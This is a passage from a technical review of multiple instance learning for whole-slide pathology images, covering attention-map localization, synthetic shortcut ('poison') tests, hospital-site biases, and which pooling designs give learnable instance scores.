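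The contribution of the tissue descriptions is also unclear. In one experiment on BRACS, adding them increased the damage from removing the selected patches only from 0.377 to 0.403. In another, averaged over nine datasets, the damage rose from 0.120 without descriptions to 0.412 with the full set. If the second result is more representative, most of the improvement comes from knowledge about tissue that slide labels don't contain.

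### Digits with known evidence

Real slides rarely come with labels for evidence *against* a diagnosis, so Chraki and colleagues also used two tasks that Hense and colleagues had built from handwritten digits. In the "four bags" task, only the digits 8 and 9 matter. Bags with an 8 but no 9 are class 1, bags with a 9 but no 8 are class 2, bags with both are class 3, and all other bags are class 0. An 8 therefore supports class 1 and counts against class 2. In the "adjacent pairs" task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4, so no single digit makes a bag positive. A 3, for example, matters only if the bag also contains a 2 or a 4.

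Their model, CAR-MIL, is ABMIL with a second attention network that shares the same feature vectors and classifier. Training rewards the second network for making the correct class look less likely while keeping its raw attention scores close to those of the first. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}},$$

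where the three terms penalise wrong predictions, too little difference between the two predictions and too much difference between the two sets of raw scores. The first network's attention should then mark evidence for the prediction, and the second's should mark evidence against it.

The table gives AUPRC for supporting evidence alone, and then averaged over supporting and opposing evidence.

| Instance score | Pairs: supporting | Pairs: both kinds | Four bags: supporting | Four bags: both kinds |
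|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.306 | 0.312 |
| ABMIL attention | 0.769 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.531 |
| ABMIL on single digits | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| TransMIL attention | 0.815 | 0.617 | 0.816 | 0.519 |
| CAR-MIL attention | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.897 |

In the four-bags task, ABMIL's attention was good at finding supporting digits, and CAR-MIL did not improve on it. CAR-MIL's large gains are in finding opposing evidence. To score the other models on this, Chraki and colleagues treated low attention as evidence against the label. That is a generous reading, because attention weights were not designed to show opposing evidence, and a digit may have low attention because it is irrelevant.

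The third row is the most useful for anyone who already has a trained model. Chraki and colleagues gave ABMIL bags containing one digit each and used its predictions as instance scores. On the four-bags task, this recovered nearly all of CAR-MIL's advantage without retraining. ABMIL had learned which digits count against a class, but its attention weights didn't show it. Single-instance predictions may be less dependable on a slide with thousands of patches, because training barely constrains the class evidence of a patch whose attention weight is always tiny.

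CAR-MIL had a small effect on localization in real slides. On CAMELYON16, ABMIL had a patch AUPRC of 0.932, while CAR-MIL had 0.948 or 0.917, depending on how it measured the distance between the two sets of scores. Adding the same training to TransMIL raised its AUPRC from 0.282 to 0.326, which is still poor.

Chraki and colleagues also removed patches from correctly classified bags, most important first. CAR-MIL's confidence fell smoothly, while ABMIL's did not fall steadily. If some highly weighted patches were evidence against the predicted class, removing them should raise confidence. But the comparison used different rankings for the two models. CAR-MIL's patches were ranked by the difference between its two attention maps, so its smooth curve supports that difference as an importance score but doesn't show that its ordinary attention map is faithful.

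### Are high-attention patches different from normal tissue?

Even without tumour outlines, researchers can test whether a highly weighted patch differs from healthy tissue by more than chance. An ordinary significance test is misleading here, because the most extreme patches out of thousands will include some that look unusual purely through noise. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* by calculating how large a difference to expect given that the patch was selected for its high attention. In a simulation with a very strict attention threshold, the false alarm rate of an ordinary test was far above the intended 5%, while theirs stayed close to it.

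One test compared each highly weighted patch with a similar patch from a separate set of normal slides. On CAMELYON16, a patch counted as highly weighted if its raw attention score was in the top 5% of scores for normal tissue. Of 1,962 such patches on slides with large tumours, 57.0% differed significantly from their normal counterparts, compared with 3.7% of 297 on normal slides.

The 1,962 patches came from nine tumour slides, about 218 per slide, and the 297 came from 30 normal slides, about ten per slide. The raw scores therefore differed clearly between tumour and normal slides. Attention weights can't differ in this way because they add up to 1 on every slide.

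The other 43% of highly weighted patches on tumour slides could be healthy tissue or tumour that the test was too weak to detect. A significant result doesn't prove that a patch is tumour either, because ink or a fold in the tissue would also differ from normal tissue. Hashimoto and colleagues also chose favourable conditions, with slides from a single hospital and only large tumours.

### What separates success from failure

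Attention does best when the task closely fits the standard MIL assumption. On CAMELYON16, a slide is positive because it contains tumour, and the model can learn what healthy lymph node looks like from the normal slides. On BRACS, the model must tell benign, atypical and malignant tissue apart. A malignant slide may contain all three, each of which could help the model decide, and an attention weight doesn't show which class a patch supports. This probably explains much of ABMIL's drop from 0.910 on CAMELYON16 to 0.560 on BRACS, but the two datasets also differ in tissue and in how completely pathologists annotated them, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

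In the digit tasks, which allow a cleaner comparison, ABMIL's attention scored 81% of the way from random to perfect AUPRC for supporting evidence when single digits determined the label, but only 50% when the label depended on pairs. This is a reason to expect weaker attention maps wherever an instance matters only in combination with others.

The type of model also matters, but its effect varies between datasets. Four groups found that TransMIL's maps were mediocre or poor on CAMELYON16, as one would expect if its transformer layers move information between patches. But its maps were much better than ABMIL's on BRACS. Sharing information between patches may help when the relevant tissue covers large regions or must be interpreted from its surroundings, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

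### Heatmaps chosen as examples

Castro-Macías and colleagues note that most work on MIL still evaluates localization only by looking at attention maps. This can easily mislead, because a model that highlights the right tissue on one slide in five will still produce about ten convincing examples for a figure from a test set of 50 slides.

Chraki and colleagues present one BRACS slide on which ABMIL's attention broadly covers the annotated cancer, and say its main fault is that it is too diffuse. They give no patch-level score for BRACS. Lolos and colleagues found that ABMIL's attention was close to chance across the BRACS test slides. They can both be right, since attention can match the annotations well on one slide even when it does poorly on average.

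*Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* shuffled the positions of the patches on breast cancer slides without changing the patches themselves. The slide AUCs of TransMIL and DSMIL barely changed, so these models made almost no use of how the tissue was arranged. A heatmap shows every patch in its original position, so a pathologist will see glands and tumour borders that had little to do with the prediction.

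## Synthetic tests that reveal shortcuts in bag-trained models

On real slides, many features of the tissue, stain and scan can correlate with a diagnosis, so it is hard to tell which ones a model uses. With artificial data, the experimenter decides what predicts the label. Raff and Holt (2023) used such data in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* to build "algorithmic unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run to catch software faults. Each test is a synthetic dataset whose training bags contain an easy signal that a valid model shouldn't use and a slightly harder one that it should. Only the easy signal changes in the test bags.

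Raff and Holt's main concern is models that treat the absence of something as evidence that a bag is positive. Under the standard MIL assumption, one positive instance makes a bag positive, whatever else the bag contains. A model that has learned "positive unless the bag contains X" breaks this rule, and anyone can fool it by adding X. Raff and Holt point out that attackers have evaded commercial antivirus software this way, by adding harmless content to malicious files. In pathology, the equivalent would be a model that overlooks a tumour because the slide also contains unrelated tissue.

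### A bait that changes sides

In the simplest test, the presence test, every instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Background instances have numbers centred on 0 with a variance of 1. Positive instances come in two kinds, chosen by coin toss. One kind has a variance of 3, and the other is centred on 1. A positive bag contains one to four positive instances and some background instances. The bait, which Raff and Holt call poison, is an instance whose numbers are all close to −10, unlike any other instance in the data.

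During training, every negative bag contains a poison instance and no positive bag does. At test time, every positive bag contains one and no negative bag does, while positive instances still appear only in positive bags. A model can fit the training bags by checking either that a positive instance is present or that poison is absent. The first rule still works on the test bags, but a model that learned the second would misclassify all of them.

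A model fails if its training AUC is above 0.5 and its test AUC is below 0.5. A test AUC of 0.5 would only mean that the model had learned nothing useful, but a lower one means that it ranks the bags backwards, which it could hardly do without using the poison.

Raff and Holt trained seven neural networks on 100,000 bags each and tested them on 10,000. They also tested seven older methods, but trained these on 1,000 bags or fewer because the methods were so slow. The table shows all the networks and one of the older methods, single-instance learning (SIL).

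| Model | How it works | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Scores each instance, then takes the maximum | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | Takes a maximum, with a probabilistic model of the instances | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | Merges the instances' features, then classifies | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| MIL-Pooling | Merges features with attention weights | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | Mixes instances in transformer layers before classifying | 1.000 | 0.000 |
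| GNN-MIL | Links instances in a graph before classifying | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | Merges features with a form of associative memory | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| SIL | Learns from copied bag labels | 1.000 | 0.998 |

mi-Net and MI-Net are very different models, although their names differ only in capitalization. Raff and Holt use the name MIL-Pooling for the attention network by Ilse and colleagues.

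Four networks went from a perfect ranking in training to a perfectly reversed one at test time. Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network as a failure too, but its training AUC was 0.495, so it never learned the task and does not strictly meet their rule. Two of the older methods also had a test AUC of 0.000. The other five passed, though one only narrowly, with 0.551.

### Why a maximum cannot use absence

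When the bag score is the highest instance score, $F(B) = \max_{x \in B} f(x)$, adding any set of instances $A$ to the bag gives

$$F(B \cup A) = \max\big(F(B),\, F(A)\big) \ge F(B).$$

When a model scores a bag by the maximum of its instance scores, adding poison can't lower the bag's score, whatever the instance scores are. The model therefore can't use the absence of poison as evidence for a positive label. *From Correlation to Causation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the proof.

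In the presence test, positive bags gain a poison instance at test time and negative bags lose one. If a model scores each bag by its highest instance score, this change can't lower the scores of positive bags or raise those of negative bags. So apart from sampling noise, the test AUC can't be lower than the AUC on new bags built like the training bags. mi-Net therefore passes because it uses the maximum, and it wouldn't have failed even with poor instance scores.

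A model that merges instance features before scoring has no such guarantee. Suppose each instance has a feature $t$ that is 1 for positive instances and 0 otherwise, and a feature $p$ that is 1 for poison instances and 0 otherwise. The model averages both features over a bag of ten instances and computes the score $\bar{t} - 5\bar{p}$.

| Bag of ten | Contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Training, positive | One positive instance | 0.1 |
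| Training, negative | One poison instance | −0.5 |
| Test, positive | One positive and one poison instance | −0.4 |
| Test, negative | Background only | 0 |

Positive bags score higher than negative ones in training but lower at test time, so the AUC falls from 1 to 0, as it did for MI-Net. Models with attention can fail in the same way, because the classifier that follows the attention weights can still treat a feature as evidence against the positive class. Raff and Holt attribute the problem to this unconstrained final layer.

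Taking the maximum of each feature separately doesn't solve the problem. If a bag contains poison, the highest value of $p$ is 1 instead of 0, and the final layer can still subtract it. The proof only applies when the model gives each instance a single score and takes the highest. It doesn't cover the max pooling that did so badly on individual slices of head scans, because that version kept the highest value of each feature.

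The proof also covers only one kind of shortcut. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that takes the maximum can still learn a false cue that appears only in positive bags, like the fork that comes with every spoon. If the poison had been in every positive training bag and moved to the negative bags at test time, mi-Net could have given poison the highest score, fitted the training bags perfectly and then ranked the test bags backwards. Raff and Holt did not run this version, so their results don't show that mi-Net or CausalMIL resists shortcuts in general.

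### Bags that need two kinds of instance

In Raff and Holt's other two tests, a bag is instead positive only if it contains both of two kinds of instance, A and B, like the sand and water in a beach photograph. Neither A nor B is positive by itself, so the tests measure whether a model can learn the combination.

In the two-concept test, a negative bag contains either one A or one B, and a positive bag contains one to four of each. Poison again appears in every negative bag during training and in every positive bag at test time.

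In the false-frequency test, the shortcut is the number of relevant instances, and there is no poison. In training, each negative bag contains one or two instances of either A or B, but not both, while each positive bag contains one or two of each. A model could reach a training AUC of about 0.94 just by counting As and Bs together. At test time, each negative bag contains 35 to 40 instances of one kind, so counting gives an AUC of 0.

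| Model | Two-concept: training AUC | Two-concept: test AUC | False-frequency: training AUC | False-frequency: test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.744 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.752 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| MIL-Pooling | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.949 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 0.997 | 0.678 | 0.995 | 0.000 |

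MIL-Pooling reached 1.000 on the two-concept test, although the same poison had completely misled it in the presence test. So merging features allows a model to use absence but doesn't guarantee that it will. The valid rule may have been easier to learn in the two-concept test because A and B form tight clusters far from the background, while the positives in the presence test overlap with it.

TransMIL failed the two-concept test but had a perfect test AUC on the false-frequency test. Raff and Holt infer that it can learn that two kinds of instance are required, but can also learn to use absence. A model that passes one test may therefore fail another, and they recommend testing each property that matters for a given use.

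mi-Net's AUC of 0.000 on the two-concept test is puzzling. mi-Net was designed for the standard assumption, so it isn't surprising that it can't learn a rule that requires two kinds of instance. Raff and Holt explain the result as overfitting, and they report that removing the poison from the test bags made no difference. But overfitting can't push a true maximum below chance here. A positive test bag contains at least one A, at least one B and background drawn in the same way as in negative bags. Whatever scores the instances get, its maximum tends to be at least as high as a negative bag's, so the AUC should be at least 0.5. Either the network that Raff and Holt tested did something else with the maximum, or the figure is wrong.

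MI-Net's result on that test has a similar problem. Its reported accuracy of 0.000 would mean that every positive bag scored below the threshold and every negative bag above it. That would make the AUC 0, but the reported AUC is 0.827. The two-concept figures therefore need some caution. The presence test results are better supported, because they agree with the algebra and Liu and colleagues later found the same pattern on real tissue.

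None of the 14 methods did well on all three tests, but a later model did. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports test AUCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915 for it. The model compares every instance with several learned patterns, keeps the best match for each pattern, and uses the lowest of these as the bag score. Adding an instance can't make any of the best matches worse, so it can't lower the bag score. Taking the lowest also means that a high-scoring bag must match every pattern, as the two-concept rule requires. However, the paper's pseudocode takes the minimum over instances instead, and in that version adding an instance could lower the score but never raise it.

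### How much a pass or a failure proves

Both rules fit every training bag, so a model that fails the presence test hasn't made a mistake about its training data. Someone who saw only those bags would have good reason to prefer the poison rule, because poison is easy to recognise. The poison rule is wrong because of the MIL assumption, which neither a merged-feature model nor its training data encodes.

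Relying on absence is therefore a fault only in tasks where the standard assumption holds. When a model distinguishes two types of lung cancer, for example, tissue typical of one type can be good evidence against the other.

The poison is also a much better predictor than most real shortcuts. It is unmistakable and appears in every negative training bag but never in a positive one. The results show that a model can rely on the poison's absence when that absence perfectly predicts a positive label, but they don't show how much it relies on absence with ordinary data. A more informative experiment would start with the poison in, say, 60% of negative bags and gradually vary that share.

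A model with a test AUC of 0 may still have learned what a positive instance looks like. In the worked example above, the score $\bar{t} - 5\bar{p}$ increases with positive instances, but one poison instance outweighs them. If the poison disappeared at test time instead of moving to the positive bags, positive bags would score 0.1 and negative bags 0, and the AUC would be 1. A model that had learned only the poison rule would get an AUC of 0.5. A test set without poison would therefore distinguish the two models, while the presence test gives both an AUC of 0.

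Raff and Holt warn that passing does not show that an algorithm is correct. Their main example is SIL, which passes even though it ignores the MIL assumption. SIL ignores the assumption in training, but its bag prediction is usually the highest instance score, and in that case the proof applies to it too.

A model can also pass the presence test while missing half of the positive instances. Suppose a model that takes a maximum recognises only one of the two kinds of positive instance and treats the other as background. About 23% of positive bags contain none of the kind it recognises. If it does no better than chance on those bags, its test AUC is about 0.88, far above the pass mark. mi-Net's AUC of 1.000 suggests that it recognised both kinds.

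Dhrubo and colleagues leave most rule-breaking models out of their main comparisons because, they argue, such models get to "cheat". The one they include, DSMIL, had a higher AUC than their own model on four of six medical datasets. On brain scans it reached 0.984, compared with 0.870. They may be right that models like DSMIL gain some of their accuracy from invalid signals, but DSMIL might also make better use of valid evidence. Its scores on ordinary test images can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

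Even when a model's design permits the right solution, training may not find it. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2025) describes a test in which neighbouring instances have to be considered together. Each bag has 15 to 45 instances in a fixed order, and each instance has 768 features, only one of them informative. In a positive bag, that feature is raised by two standard deviations in three adjacent instances. One such instance is hard to detect alone, because the highest of 30 ordinary values will also be about two standard deviations above the mean. The sum of the three values is much easier to detect, because it is raised by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations.

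Because Harvey and colleagues know how the bags are made, they can calculate the best achievable AUC. With 10,000 training bags, attention, max and mean pooling all fell at least 0.04 short of it. TransMIL, which was designed to use relationships between instances, fell at least 0.03 short, and the smoothing model SmAP came within 0.014. TransMIL came close to the best achievable AUC when Harvey and colleagues set its parameters by hand, so a better solution was available but ordinary training didn't reach it.

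Because the best possible performance on this test is known, it can measure how far a model falls short, which is more informative than a pass or fail. But like Raff and Holt's tests, it checks only bag predictions, not instance scores.

### The same bait on real tissue

Liu and colleagues repeated the presence test with slides from CAMELYON16 and also used its tumour outlines to check patch scores. In the training set, they tinted a random 20% of the patches on each normal slide green. In the test set, they tinted 20% of the patches on tumour slides instead. All 11 models reached a slide AUC of 1.00 on the training slides.

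The table compares eight of them with the same models trained and tested on ordinary slides. Patch F1 combines the share of flagged patches that are tumour with the share of tumour patches that the model flags.

| Model | Slide AUC, ordinary | Slide AUC, tinted | Patch F1, ordinary | Patch F1, tinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.805 | 0.007 | 0.157 | 0.142 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.862 | 0.010 | 0.164 | 0.122 |
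| AEM | 0.811 | 0.000 | 0.326 | 0.118 |
| Conjunctive | 0.812 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| DSMIL | 0.773 | 0.377 | 0.247 | 0.312 |
| mi-Net | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| CausalMIL | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.365 | 0.366 |
| FocusMIL | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.400 | 0.384 |

All the attention-based models had a slide AUC below 0.5 on the tinted slides, while the three models that take the maximum over instance scores (the last three rows) were barely affected. FocusMIL, Liu and colleagues' own model, limits how much detail it can keep about each patch. DSMIL's result varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.776.

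Patch F1 fell by about two thirds for AEM, which adds a penalty to spread out its attention, and by three quarters for Conjunctive, which combines attention with instance scores. A likely reason is that training moves attention on normal slides towards the strongest evidence against tumour, which here is the tinted patches. Tinted patches on a tumour slide could then attract attention too, and a pathologist would see them highlighted as if they were cancer.

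But ABMIL's patch F1 hardly changed, even though its slide AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.007. Its patch scores were poor with or without the tint. A reversed slide ranking therefore doesn't show how much worse the heatmap has become. The worked example with mean pooling is more extreme. That model's bag AUC was 0, but scoring each instance by $t - 5p$ gives positives 1, background 0 and poison −5, so the instance AUC is 1.

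A model that isn't misled by the tint can still score patches inaccurately. mi-Net did as well on the tinted slides as on ordinary ones, but its patch F1 was only 0.384 on both. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network that produces the feature vectors with one trained on pathology images, mi-Net's patch F1 on ordinary slides rose to 0.579, a much bigger change than the tint had caused.

### Hospitals as a natural shortcut

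Real slides carry something similar to a tint, because hospitals preserve tissue differently, use different stain recipes and scan on different machines. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network to identify which hospital contributed a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images. Across six types of cancer, its AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between patient populations probably account for little of this. Standard methods for evening out the colours helped only modestly, and the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

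MIL models usually start from feature vectors produced by a network trained beforehand, and these vectors also contain information about which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) tested this on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on photographs of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA did so with over 86% accuracy.

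The signature becomes a shortcut when hospitals also differ in what the model is supposed to predict. Howard and colleagues checked for this by training models with two kinds of data split. The ordinary split allowed slides from the same hospital in both the training and test data, while the stricter one kept all of a hospital's slides in one or the other. They tried to keep the mix of labels the same in both splits, and succeeded for most of the features they tested.

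| Predicted from the slide | AUC, hospitals shared | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Models could predict 56 features when the training and test sets shared hospitals, but they could no longer predict 20 of those when the hospitals were kept separate. In breast cancer, their apparent ability to predict ancestry disappeared. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry, and models tested on hospitals they had trained on were more likely to mistake its patients of European ancestry for patients of African ancestry. For the rare mutations,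 chance may explain part of the drop.

Predictions of features that pathologists can see under the microscope were much more stable. Those of tumour grade and of hormone receptor status in breast cancer barely changed. The hospital signature was present in those slides too, so an available shortcut doesn't always make predictions much worse. In the presence test, by contrast, the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and the valid signal is deliberately harder to learn.

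Howard and colleagues also created an artificial shortcut using 69 patients from a single hospital. Their models had to pick out a group of 23 slides, and did so perfectly when all 23 had an artificial stain. Converting the images to greyscale reduced the AUC only to 0.934, so the stain's effect did not depend on colour alone.

The proof about maximums covers adding instances to a bag, as Raff and Holt's poison does, but not altering the instances already there. A hospital's stain changes every instance on the slide, so the proof doesn't rule out a shortcut based on stain. Suppose one hospital contributed only healthy slides to the training data. A model that takes a maximum could learn to give a low score to any patch with that hospital's stain, since this would fit all of the hospital's training slides. When the hospital later sends a slide with a tumour, the tumour patches have the stain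 too, and the model may miss them all. Liu and colleagues' tint test doesn't rule this out either, because they tinted only 20% of the patches and left most of the tumour unchanged.

A heatmap may not reveal this kind of shortcut. If the stain shifts every patch's score by the same amount, rescaling the scores within the slide removes the shift, so the heatmap looks the same as it would without the stain, even if the slide prediction has changed.

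Liu and colleagues trained models on slides from three hospitals in the CAMELYON17 collection and tested them on slides from two others. mi-Net and CausalMIL, which had passed the presence test, had slide AUCs of 0.507 and 0.510, no better than guessing. ABMIL, which had failed it, reached 0.788, and FocusMIL reached 0.872. Liu and colleagues attribute the two poor results to memorisation of individual training patches, so a hospital shortcut may not be the cause. With features from a network trained on pathology images, the differences nearly disappeared, with AUCs of 0.944 for mi-Net, 0.954 for CausalMIL, 0.953 for FocusMIL and 0.926 for ABMIL. Liu and colleagues credit that network's training, which included randomly altered copies of images and so encouraged it to ignore differences unrelated to the tissue.

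## Which model designs tie instance scores to the bag prediction

Someone who needs reliable patch scores could choose a model that computes its slide prediction from them. How much this helps depends on what else goes into each score. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) sort MIL networks into five designs and offer a theory of which ones can learn to label instances.

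In the table, $h_i$ is the feature vector of instance $i$, $a_i$ is its attention weight and $c$ is a classifier. Jang and Kwon use the term "embedding pooling" only for models that merge feature vectors without attention.

| Design | Bag score | Instance score | Do other instances affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance pooling | $\max_i c(h_i)$, or the mean | $c(h_i)$ | No |
| Embedding pooling | $c(\text{mean of the } h_i)$, or the maximum | None built in | – |
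| Attention pooling | $c(\sum_i a_i h_i)$ | $a_i$ | Yes |
| Additive pooling | $\sum_i c(a_i h_i)$ | $c(a_i h_i)$ | Yes, through $a_i$ |
| Conjunctive pooling | $\sum_i a_i\, c(h_i)$ | $c(h_i)$ | No |

Attention pooling classifies the attention-weighted sum of the instances' feature vectors. Additive pooling classifies each weighted vector separately and adds up the results, so every instance has its own term in the bag score. Conjunctive pooling classifies each unweighted vector $h_i$, then multiplies the result, $c(h_i)$, by the instance's attention weight. Duplicating every patch on a slide changes the attention weights and therefore the additive scores, but $c(h_i)$ stays the same.

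The three designs give the same bag score if $c$ is linear and has no constant term, because then $c(a_i h_i) = a_i\, c(h_i)$. An attention network with such a $c$ already contains the conjunctive instance score, which its user can get by reading $c(h_i)$ instead of $a_i$. Chraki and colleagues did something similar when they gave ABMIL one digit at a time, and found opposing evidence that its attention weights did not show.

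### Jang and Kwon's condition

Jang and Kwon use the standard definition of learnability from statistical learning theory. Let $R_i(f)$ be the expected loss of a classifier $f$ on instance $i$, and let $\hat f$ be the classifier that training produces. The instance is learnable if, with enough training data,

$$P\big(R_i(\hat f) - \inf_f R_i(f) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every data distribution under consideration. In words, training must very probably produce a classifier almost as good as the best one available. Jang and Kwon assume that a design can learn to classify bags and ask when it can also learn to classify every instance in them.

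Jang and Kwon's central condition is that an instance's score must depend only on that instance. Embedding pooling fails because its classifier works on a vector that merges the instances. Attention and additive pooling fail because the weights depend on the rest of the bag. Instance pooling meets the condition if the instances in a bag are statistically independent. If they aren't, Jang and Kwon argue that it can't learn even the bag labels. They conclude that conjunctive pooling is the only one of the five designs that is learnable for instances whether or not the instances are independent.

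### Results on digits

To test the theory, Jang and Kwon made bags of ten handwritten digits. A bag gets label 1 if it contains a 3 and a 5, label 2 if it contains a 1 but no 7, label 3 if it contains a 1 and a 7, and label 0 otherwise.

| Model | Design | Bag AUC | Instance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | Attention | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| Loss-Attention | Attention | 0.957 | 0.795 |
| SA-AbMILP | Attention, after mixing instances | 0.955 | 0.546 |
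| TransMIL | Attention, after mixing instances | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive MIL | Additive | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive MIL | Conjunctive | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL performed best on bags and worst on instances, where it scored barely above chance. Conjunctive MIL's bag AUC was 0.016 lower than TransMIL's, but its instance AUC was 0.415 higher.

Jang and Kwon also varied the softmax temperature. Higher temperatures make the attention weights more equal. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increased the additive model's instance AUC from 0.767 to 0.853, while its bag AUC stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. This supports their view that the weights were interfering with the additive scores. The conjunctive model's instance AUC was about 0.95 at every temperature.

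The conjunctive model did less well on macro-F1, scoring 0.643 for instances and 0.792 for bags. This may be partly because of the task. A 1 is evidence for label 2 in a bag without a 7 but for label 3 in a bag with a 7, and a score based on the 1 alone can't reflect that difference.

The comparison of instance scores also leaves out instance pooling, so it doesn't show whether conjunctive pooling is any better than simply scoring each digit and taking the maximum. Jang and Kwon did test instance pooling on bags, and it did badly:

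| Design | Bag macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Instance pooling (three models) | 0.234 to 0.362 |
| Additive pooling | 0.531 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.754 |
| Attention pooling (four models) | 0.754 to 0.794 |
| No pooling, all ten digits kept separate | 0.770 |

A maximum works poorly here. In a bag with a 1 and a 7, the 7 has to raise the score for label 3 above the scores for all other labels. The same 7 will then also move the prediction towards label 3 when the 1 is missing and the correct label is 0.

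This large loss in exchange for simple instance scores applies when the bag label depends on a combination of instances. Under the standard MIL assumption, one positive instance is enough to make a bag positive, so a maximum is the right rule. On ordinary CAMELYON16 slides, Liu and colleagues found almost no difference in slide AUC between mi-Net, which uses a maximum, and ABMIL.

The additive model's weak bag results don't seem to carry over to slides either. *LadderMIL* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ABMIL on CAMELYON16. The additive model's slide AUC was 0.739 against ABMIL's 0.621 with patch features from a network trained on everyday photographs, and 0.980 against 0.943 with features from one trained on pathology images.

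### Using position without putting it in the score

In a time series or a video, the order of the instances often matters. A model can use this order by adding a position code to each instance's feature vector, or by running a recurrent layer, which mixes information from earlier instances into later ones. Either method breaks Jang and Kwon's condition if the instance score uses the altered features, so Jang and Kwon tried using these features only to compute the attention weights.

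They tested this with a conjunctive model on WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset of time series with a known label for each time point. The table shows how well the model ranked the time points, measured by NDCG, which is 1 when all the positive ones come first.

| Position information used for | Position codes | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Attention only | 0.727 | 0.714 |
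| Instance prediction only | 0.642 | 0.523 |
| Both | 0.665 | 0.620 |

Position information helped when only the attention used it and hurt whenever the instance prediction used it. A second measure, based on how quickly the prediction changes when the top-ranked time points are removed, moved in the same direction in all six cases. But the evidence comes from one synthetic dataset, and Jang and Kwon report no error bars.

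Another test used real surveillance video, with labels for whole videos and predictions for short snippets and for four patches within each snippet. A conjunctive model that used a recurrent layer only for attention scored 0.91 on patches. An ordinary conjunctive model scored 0.85, the same as instance pooling, so conjunctive pooling by itself made no difference to the patch scores on this dataset.

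### What the theorems guarantee

A design described as "not learnable" lacks a guarantee that covers every distribution, but it can still do very well on a particular dataset. For example, attention pooling fails Jang and Kwon's condition, yet the attention maps of ABMIL and CLAM had patch AUPRCs above 0.93 on CAMELYON16.

Information from outside an instance can also improve its score. Castro-Macías and colleagues' smoothing operator, which shares features between neighbouring patches, greatly improved ABMIL's patch scores on the same slides. Harvey and colleagues estimated the best achievable slice AUC for CT scans with a classifier that uses 12 to 35 consecutive slices, because an abnormality in one slice usually continues into the next. A rule against using outside information would exclude that classifier.

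The positive verdicts are harder to accept. In Jang and Kwon's definition of the MIL problem, the training data for instance $i$ pair it with the label of its bag:

$$S_i = \{(x_i^1, y^1), \dots, (x_i^m, y^m)\}.$$

If the loss also uses the bag label, a design is learnable when it learns to predict bag labels well from single instances. In a dataset where spoons are the positive instances and every spoon comes with a fork, a fork predicts the bag label as well as a spoon does, so the best classifier also labels forks positive. If the loss instead uses the instance's own label, learnability can't be guaranteed for every distribution, because no training method can tell spoons from forks using those bag labels. Neither choice of loss gives a general guarantee that conjunctive pooling will find the positive instances.

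The proofs have gaps too. The proof for instance pooling replaces the loss on a bag with the sum of the losses on its instances. With max pooling, these can be very different, since a model can classify a slide correctly while missing most of its tumour patches.

For conjunctive pooling, the proof treats the bag loss as a weighted sum of instance losses, $R_{\text{bag}} = \sum_i a_i R_i$. This isn't true in general, since the loss of an average prediction usually differs from the average of the losses. Even if it were true, it would only imply that

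$$R_i \le \frac{R_{\text{bag}}}{a_i}.$$

With a bag loss of 0.01 and a weight of 0.0001, the limit is 100, which doesn't constrain a loss that only ranges from 0 to 1. In conjunctive pooling, as with the class evidence in an attention model, training therefore barely constrains the score of a patch with a tiny weight.

Shortcuts can also mislead conjunctive models, as Liu and colleagues' green tint did completely in one case. Jang and Kwon's digit results are good evidence that conjunctive scores can work well, but the theorems don't prove that they will.

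### Are additive contributions exact?

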